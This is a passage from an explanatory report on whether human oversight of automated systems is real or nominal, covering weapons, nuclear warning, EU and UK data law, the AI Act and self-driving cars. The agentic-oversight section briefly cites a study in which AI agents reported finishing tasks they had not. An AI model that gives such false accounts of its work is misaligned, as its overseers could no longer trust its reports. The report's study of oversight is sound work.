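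Military law also has lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough. They are easiest to prove against someone who personally failed to perform a specific check. An operator could therefore be disciplined for a careless approval even if nobody faces a war crimes charge over the system that made such approvals routine.

### What counts as appropriate human judgement

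US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) notes that the directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand these weapons, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

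The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government has said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, so a commander may exercise judgement in deciding to switch a system on, without approving each shot. The directive also concerns weapons, whereas software like Maven recommends targets that people then attack with ordinary missiles. Much of what such software does therefore appears to fall outside these rules.

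UN talks have moved towards similar wording. Wood traces the term "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36, who called in 2013 for such control over individual attacks. Government experts discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva now use "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older term too political. Their 2025 draft would require a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it, and calls for a responsible chain of command.

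The draft is not binding. States gave the group until 2026 to finish its work, but it operates by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement that most want. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three opponents.

A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's defence against missiles and a list of people to kill need different kinds of checking, but it also lets an army decide that 20 seconds of review is appropriate. To prevent that, states would have to agree on what a reviewer must be able to find out before she approves an attack.

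### Control before launch

Wood argues that people can control a weapon without watching it. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature, although she does not approve each adjustment. Wood then imagines a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. One day, when a colleague with a medical condition is visiting, it cools the office because the owner is wearing a thick sweater. The outcome is bad, but the owner still had control and should have planned for the visit. Wood therefore rejects the tracking condition, which would require the thermostat to respond to the colleague's needs.

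For weapons, Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon follows them. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also limit its range and set it to switch off after an hour. Wood adds that a rule requiring human control over each attack would prohibit existing missile defences that have to act faster than people can.

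Wood states that the argument holds only if the people who deploy the weapon act in good faith and the weapon does not keep learning during a mission.

The Tornado shooting supports Wood's view of where control lies. Whoever chose the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles probably had more influence on the result than the crew did in the minute they had. But those criteria were also a limit set in advance, and they were badly wrong for that war. Minab is a harder case for Wood's recommendation to set a fairly precise time and place for an attack. A strike on a known building does that, but the limit gave no protection because the information behind it was false.

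Miller (2025) takes the opposing view in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. He would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop and allow some with a human on the loop under strict conditions. He argues that only people can understand moral principles, and that programmers can give a machine only rough substitutes, such as an instruction to shoot at armed figures in light blue uniforms when nobody else is nearby. He doubts that these substitutes will ever match the judgement of a competent commander, because the principles need constant interpretation as war changes.

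Miller's argument gives a good reason to want human judgement, but a live overseer can supply it only if she can see what is happening and has time to think. The Patriot crew saw only a symbol on a screen. Miller accepts that effective control requires competent people and suitable technology, and many on-the-loop arrangements would also fail that standard. Whether live oversight or limits set in advance work better may depend on the weapon. Preset limits suit an anti-missile system at sea, where few civilians are nearby, whereas an attack in a city needs someone who can learn new facts and call it off.

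Wood and Miller disagree less about responsibility, and neither puts all the blame on the operator. Wood holds the people who set the limits responsible for what follows. Miller says that political leaders and commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are morally responsible for the harm if they know or should know the risk, and that designers, manufacturers and operators with the same knowledge share that responsibility.

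In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that much of this debate overlooks what responsibility is. The word comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and she understands it as a relationship in which people answer to those their actions affect and treat them as human beings instead of data points. She objects that work on "responsible AI" is mostly about making weapons comply with the law, when a lawful attack can still be wrong. She also wants us to ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* similarly warns against confusing the ability to trace a decision with accountability for it.

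Schwarz's account explains why a complete log of the Minab strike would not be enough for the families. They could learn which record was wrong and who pressed which button, and still have nobody who answers to them. Her account is less useful for dividing responsibility among an analyst, a commander and a software company, because all three affected the same people. A word's origin also cannot show what responsibility requires today. Armed forces still need rules they can test, so her criticism works better as a warning about what compliance leaves out than as a replacement for it.

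### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

In nuclear command, a national leader makes the final decision, with far more authority than a claims reviewer but little time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15. Detecting the launch, assessing it and passing on orders take up much of that time. By common estimates, a US president would have roughly six to ten minutes to decide whether to launch the country's land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them.

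The deadline depends on policy as well as on how quickly the missiles arrive. A president who is willing to wait out an attack can retaliate later with submarines, which are hard to find and destroy. The pressure to decide quickly comes mainly from plans to launch the land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them.

Two false alarms show what can happen in those minutes. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had accidentally fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and concluded the alarm was false.

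On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. His job was to evaluate the warning and report it to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently confused the satellites.

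### What a pledge to keep a human in the decision covers

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment jointly with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

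The US-China statement covers only the decision itself, so a government could automate the warning, the assessment of the attack and the list of possible responses without breaking it. The 2022 commitments are better because they also cover the actions that inform the decision. But a government could meet them with an officer who passes on a computer's assessment in seconds, because they don't specify how much that officer must be able to check.

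A leader in this position has to rely on others to tell her whether an attack is under way. If an automated system combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, she may also lose the benefit of independent sources. In 1979, officers could check the computer's display against the sensors directly, but an error in software that merges data from different sensors could appear on every screen.

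The options a system presents to a leader matter as much as its warning. A system that ranks several ways to retaliate, with a countdown beside each, could make waiting look like a failure to decide, even if waiting is the safest choice. Automated conventional forces could also escalate a crisis before it reaches the leader, who would then have only bad responses to choose from, to events that no person ordered. There is no direct evidence of how leaders would behave. Horowitz and Kahn's participants judged pictures of aircraft, which is very different from deciding on nuclear war.

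Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If engineers cut false alarms to 1 day in 100,000, half of the alarms would still be false. A false alarm would then come about once in 274 years, so the officers on duty would probably never have seen one. These numbers are invented, and an attack would be more likely in a crisis, but they show why a leader should hesitate even when a system has an almost perfect record.

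Automation could still make nuclear war less likely. Better sensors would produce fewer false alarms, and faster analysis could leave a leader more time to think. Whether the risk falls depends on whether governments let the leader use the time saved or adopt plans that require an even faster response.

The 1983 alarm is good evidence for keeping a person with real discretion in the warning process. Petrov met most of the conditions for real control. He understood the system well enough to doubt it, had a few minutes to decide, and had the authority to report his own judgement. He also used his own idea of what an American attack would look like, which the satellites did not provide. An officer whose only job was to confirm that the computer had raised an alarm would have passed it on.

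Petrov's case is a single example, and its outcome depended partly on luck. He said he had not been certain. His reasoning would have failed if the United States had begun with a small attack, and another officer might have reported the launches as real. Such a report would not necessarily have led to war, because the officer on duty did not control any missiles and his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. Russia later said that its procedures required confirmation from several sources, so no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war. The case therefore supports a process with several people and independent sensors at least as much as it supports trusting one person's instinct.

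Petrov's case also shows that an overseer can suffer for correctly overruling a machine. He said his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. He believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

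## What the law counts as real human involvement

Some laws restrict a decision only if no person took part in it. An organisation can then avoid the restriction by adding a person, even one who does very little. If a lender rejects 100,000 loan applications a year and an employee spends 1.2 seconds signing each rejection, the pace of Cigna's doctors, the work takes about 33 hours. Reading each file for ten minutes would take more than 16,000 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. Unless the law distinguishes between these two kinds of review, the quick signature is the cheapest way to comply.

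Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies and found three approaches to human oversight.

| What the policy emphasises | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
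| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

The counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, which Green included because they were controversial.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

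A token reviewer can therefore deprive people of a real review. If a court accepts that someone who signed without reading the file took part in the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the person affected loses its right to have a human look at the case afterwards.

Green notes that the word "solely", read literally, exempts any decision with nominal human involvement from the rule. Regulators have tried to prevent this. In 2018 a working party of European data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and in 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Both also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Frequent agreement is as poor a test as a low override rate, and a company worried about it could encourage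 reviewers to change correct outputs.

The Dutch data protection authority focuses more on the reviewer's job. Its guidance asks organisations about their people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming* reports that when the authority consulted on the guidance, it warned that time pressure or an unclear system can affect a reviewer's decision.

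In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to Uber's taxi platform. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków manually investigated every case in which its software suspected a driver of fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. This approach puts the burden of proof on the company, which, unlike the drivers, can see what its reviewers do.

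In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the process, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French authority that received the drivers' complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the fine stands, other companies will have a strong reason to put a person in the process, but little guidance on how much that person has to do.

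### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU Court of Justice considered a different way around Article 22 in a case involving SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

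Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effects are significant enough. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though a bank made the final decision.

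The court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. Article 22 comes with a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give this information, and the bank usually could not because it did not have it.

The court considered how much the score influenced what happened, and did not address whether the bank's employee could have ignored it. This test is a better way to detect nominal control than checking whether someone signed. The ruling also places legal duties on the company that made the score, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame falls on the employee. In the Netherlands, the ruling led finance ministers to question whether the tax authority's profiling was lawful.

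But the court set no threshold for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, and other cases may have no such finding. A bank that follows a score in 70% of cases could argue that it does not rely on the score "strongly". The concern about a gap in protection also arose because one company produced the score and another used it. If a bank calculates its own scores, it has the information itself, and a court may have to decide the harder question of what the bank's employees contributed.

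### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system the Act classes as high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the article by adding a reviewer. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public services. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the article in full.

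| Paragraph | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system where feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both |
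| 4(a) | The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions |
| 4(b) | She must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
| 4(c) | She must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | She must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 4(e) | She must be able to intervene, or stop the system safely |
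| 5 | When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it |

Paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The two-person rule also does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities when EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, although these are some of the uses where a wrong match could do the most harm.

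Article 14 covers three of the four things an overseer needs, which are understanding, authority and a means of intervening, but it does not mention the fourth, time. A provider could build an excellent interface and a working stop button for a deployer that gives its staff four seconds per case. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

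The clause on automation bias is also weak. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Human involvement can still help a system escape these duties at an earlier stage. Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, provided they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that wants to use it has a reason to describe its product as a modest aid to a human expert, however people use it in practice.

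Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards for complying with the Act.

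Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so an arrangement with a human on the loop could comply if she can monitor the AI agent and stop it in time. The concern quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), that the oversight requirement may be "fundamentally incompatible" with agents because companies build them to act independently, therefore goes too far. Stopping an agent in time is still difficult when it works faster than she can read.

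### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and has since replaced it with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

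They also let an organisation make most significant decisions automatically, provided it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

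This could reduce the number of token reviewers, because a company that admits its decisions are automatic now has less to lose. It still has some reason to claim human involvement because, as Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, the safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. For public authorities, Huq looks to an older rule from the *Tameside* case, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find the relevant information. An official who signs a recommendation without asking what it rests on might breach that duty, but the duty does not help someone rejected by a private employer.

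The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that say which cases qualify. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
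- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data into account.

She should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of her involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement, which rules out the control through limits set in advance that Wood defends for weapons. Cigna's doctors would fail this test even if they had full authority to reject a denial, because they did not look at the patient's file.

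These criteria are sensible, but in November 2026 the regulator still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore falls outside that definition even if the officer never uses the opportunity, so the law openly accepts nominal control here.

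### Washington State's facial recognition law

Washington's 2020 law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Adding a reviewer does not remove any of an agency's other duties. Reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decision, but the law, like Article 14, does not specify how much time they must have.

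A case from Detroit, where this law does not apply, suggests what such a rule has to prevent. Police there arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The police chief blamed them too, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. That error rate gave the officers good reason to doubt the match, and Green accepts that they could have been more thorough. But the chief had chosen to use the system, and he publicly blamed people below him.

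### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Green has two objections to policies like these. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask. He identifies three things that policymakers usually mean by meaningful oversight, and argues that each either fails to help or is very hard to achieve:

1. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the system. Most judges already can, and they often override risk scores in ways that make decisions harsher or more biased.
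2. Reviewers must understand the system. In several experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when these were wrong.
3. Reviewers must weigh all the relevant information. In practice they tend to defer to the system, or to give more weight to whatever it emphasises.

This is a well-supported warning against assuming that oversight works, but it is too strong as a claim that people can't provide it. Green cites the Allegheny call screeners as an exception, and the sepsis physicians are a later one. Both groups had information that the software lacked, and a rule could require that overseers have such information.

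His second objection is that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems. The public and policymakers feel safe because a person is checking, so they ask fewer questions about whether the system is good enough to use. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

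Green's best evidence is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about a risk score called COMPAS. The court knew of concerns about the score's accuracy and bias, but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score is not allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's concerns about it.

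In *Loomis*, a court accepted a doubtful tool partly because a human would be involved. The Detroit case is weaker evidence of this effect, since the department might have bought the software even if nobody had promised to review its matches. Showing that oversight policies generally lead to worse systems would require comparing what agencies adopt with and without such policies. Green concludes that governments should stop relying on individual reviewers as their main protection and review the decision to adopt an algorithm instead.

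### The case for contest and appeal

A defender of these laws can reply that even imperfect review gives people someone to appeal to. Review after a complaint is also easier to do well than routine approval, because the person affected can supply facts that the system never had, and contested decisions are probably wrong more often. If half of the contested decisions were wrong, the hypothetical reviewer who turned 8 errors into 9.5 in routine cases would correct 30 errors for every correct decision she overturned.

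The Uber drivers' experience shows why the right to information matters. In *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the drivers' union ADCU reports that the appeal court ordered Uber to explain the factors behind its decisions so that drivers could challenge them. A lower court later found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases. The right to contest helped these drivers, but they needed a union, two courts and several years to use it.

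Green answers that people must ask for this kind of review after the harm has happened, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The American nursing-facility denials support both sides, since appeals nearly always succeeded but few patients made them. Rights to contest and appeal help those who use them but do little for everyone else. They are also a reason to be strict about token reviewers, because a token reviewer's involvement can remove the right to this better kind of review.

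### Why compliance is hard to test

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways an auditor might check whether a company meets Article 14. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had training, and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but a company could satisfy every item with an overseer who never catches an error. Longer lists do not solve the problem, because they have no natural limit and could include anything from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of her shift.

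The other way is to measure whether overseers detect wrong outputs and correct them. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs experts in human behaviour, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff could invalidate earlier results.

Even a simple test of whether an overseer catches errors takes a lot of work. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an auditor wants to see how an overseer handles 20 errors. The overseer would have to review 20,000 cases on average, which takes 400 hours at 72 seconds each. If she caught 16 of the 20 errors, her true hit rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The auditor could plant errors to save time, but an overseer who sees errors more often than usual may become more alert.

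Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't say what share of errors they must catch, so a precise measurement of their oversight would not settle whether it meets the requirement. For unfair outputs there is no agreed right answer, because the common definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if a company may justify it afterwards as the best available. Small businesses, meanwhile, may avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law demands. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

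The technical standards will probably determine which method companies use. Once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. If the standard for human oversight is a checklist, a provider could gain that presumption before anyone has measured whether overseers catch the system's errors.

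## Proposals to make oversight real or to move the blame

Software can give an overseer more time for each review by sending her only the cases most likely to be wrong. Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half the women, an AI system scored the images first, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that this cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

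The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which may explain part of the gain, and at least one person still read every image. If an organisation stops reviewing the apparently safe cases, nobody will see the software's high-confidence mistakes unless someone checks a random sample of those cases.

### More time, a first opinion and the authority to stop

Extra time can help even if the number of cases stays the same. In a 2022 online experiment, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people who had longer to decide were more likely to reject an AI's wrong prediction. The obstacle is the cost of staff time, which the organisation often bought the software to reduce.

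Another proposal is to make the overseer commit to her own answer before she sees the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 199 online participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested making people wait for the advice or ask for it. People given these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped most. Committing to an answer first does not always work, as the system-malfunction experiment with doctors showed, and it requires a full human decision in every case, which cancels much of what automation saves. A hospital may still want it for the legal advantage that the mock-jury experiment suggested.

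Giving people the authority to stop a system is easy, but they may not use it. Airlines commonly require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is not stable by a set height, and many promise not to punish pilots for doing so. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reported in 2017 that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most unstable approaches that continue end safely, so abandoning one usually seems only to have wasted fuel and delayed the flight. An overseer who halts a system has the same problem, because nobody sees the accident she prevented. An employer that wants people to stop a system has to accept many stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

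### Testing overseers with planted errors

Airports have long measured whether their security staff are paying attention. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. An office could similarly mix known errors into a reviewer's work, record which ones she corrects, and withdraw any she misses before they take effect. It would also need to include cases known to be right, to check that she is not just rejecting more of everything.

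Planted errors can improve a reviewer's performance as well as measure it. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. But if planted errors make a reviewer more alert, her hit rate on them could overstate how well she catches real errors when none are planted.

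Planting only a few errors reduces this problem but makes the estimate less precise. If 2 of a reviewer's 400 daily cases contain a planted error, she sees 40 in a month of 20 working days. If she catches 12, her true hit rate could plausibly be between 18% and 45%. Pooling the results of ten such reviewers would narrow the range to between 26% and 35%, which is precise enough to judge the arrangement as a whole but doesn't show how well each reviewer performs.

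Testers can also plant only the errors they can imagine, so it is only limited reassurance when a reviewer catches most of the obvious ones. A low catch rate is strong evidence of a problem, because someone who misses obvious errors will probably miss subtle ones too.

Organisations could publish hit rates, false override rates and review times. The public learned how quickly Cigna's doctors worked only because reporters obtained internal records. Publishing the figures would also make it harder to shift blame, because a company that has measured a hit rate of 14% cannot easily claim it was relying on the reviewer. Scores for named individuals could have the opposite effect, by giving an employer evidence against someone whose caseload caused the misses. It would be safer to publish results by team, next to the caseload, and to have an outsider choose the planted errors so that the company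 cannot pick easy ones.

### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure meaningful human control more broadly. In February 2021 they had 21 people without medical training play a doctor in a pandemic, with three intensive care beds and six ward beds to allocate. Each participant sorted 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each of three arrangements. In one, the AI gave advice. In another, the participant handed some patients to the AI. In the third, the AI sorted every patient itself, following the guidelines and the participant's stated values.

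| Kind of control | How the researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Participants rated their control and their satisfaction with four of the decisions | No significant difference between arrangements |
| Normative | A medical expert judged which decisions followed the guidelines | Best when person and AI divided the patients, second best with advice. The AI alone was not significantly better than unaided participants |
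| Moral | The researchers compared decisions with participants' views on age, gender, marital status and profession | No relationship between views and decisions |

Only the normative measure distinguished between the arrangements. On the subjective measure, participants did not report significantly less control when the AI made every decision, which may be the most useful result. With 21 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the result is a reason to distrust a company that cites its reviewers' confidence as proof of oversight.

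Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that the normative measure has a different flaw, because a team can follow the guidelines without any human influence. An excellent AI would score well even if its overseer did nothing. Participants always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of their later improvement. Planting errors is a more direct test because it shows whether the person changes a wrong result.

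### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Instead of relying on individual reviewers, Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. Its justification would then need democratic review and approval. Under this proposal, Detroit's police chief would have had to defend his unreliable facial recognition system before any officer used it.

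Nobody has compared agencies that follow such a rule with agencies that do not, so the case for it rests mainly on the failures of the present approach. Drug regulation is an encouraging precedent, since companies must test medicines before selling them. But unlike a pill, oversight changes after its trial with every new caseload, software update or member of staff, so the agency would have to repeat its tests.

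People also make serious mistakes without predictive software, as the nursing-facility denials showed. If regulators demand strong evidence for a new system and none for the human procedure it would replace, the proposal could keep the worse of the two in place. Regulators could avoid this by comparing them. A harder problem is that a city council without technical staff might approve whatever the agency submits, so the council's review would also be token.

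Systems also need oversight after they are approved for use. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, a designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining after complaints. The designer and the compliance officer can see patterns that the radiologist cannot, though usually only after some patients have received wrong results.

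### Setting the rules before an agent acts

Approving every action of an AI agent defeats the purpose of having one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that people exercise much of their control in advance. The person in charge, called the principal, writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

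One example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. She could have approved every refusal without noticing this pattern, but reviewing the whole week reveals it. She can then add her commitment to supervising students to the agenda.

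The principal owes an explanation to those affected by harm that occurs within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong. She is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The agent's provider must answer too if its technology failed to make the agent follow a reasonable agenda. Someone in a moral crumple zone would benefit from this distinction between explaining a failure and being blamed for it.

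Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspections can be "ritualised into oversight theatre". Inspecting an agent's records is also a monitoring job, and a person's attention can fade there too. The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not. They say organisations should postpone high-risk agents until a principal can express her reasons to the system, read what it did and make her revisions take effect.

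The proposal is philosophical, and nobody has tested whether agents cause less harm under it. It also suits a research leader with her own agent better than an employee whose company sets the agenda. The employee would have to explain rules she did not write, much like the bankers who had to explain the software's loan refusals.

### Protecting the person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further and removes the duty to watch. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, argued in 2022 that nobody should have to respond to events while a car drives itself unless the car prompts them to take over, according to The Independent. Under their proposals, the company behind the car would face regulatory sanctions instead, according to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*.

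The government may authorise a car under the Act only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it and ready to intervene immediately. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. The person in position to take control while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, but she can still be guilty of offences that concern her own condition, such as being drunk.

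The car may issue a "transition demand" for her to take over. The government must set rules meant to ensure that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, alert her again when the time runs out, and handle the situation safely if she does nothing.

| Situation | Is the user-in-charge protected? |
|---|---|
| The car drives itself and has made no demand | Yes |
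| The car has made a demand and the time to respond is still running | Yes |
| The time has run out and she has not taken over | No, for anything that happens afterwards |
| The time has run out, and the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely without her | Yes |
| She has taken over, but the offence results from something the car did earlier | Yes, unless careless driving on her part also contributed |
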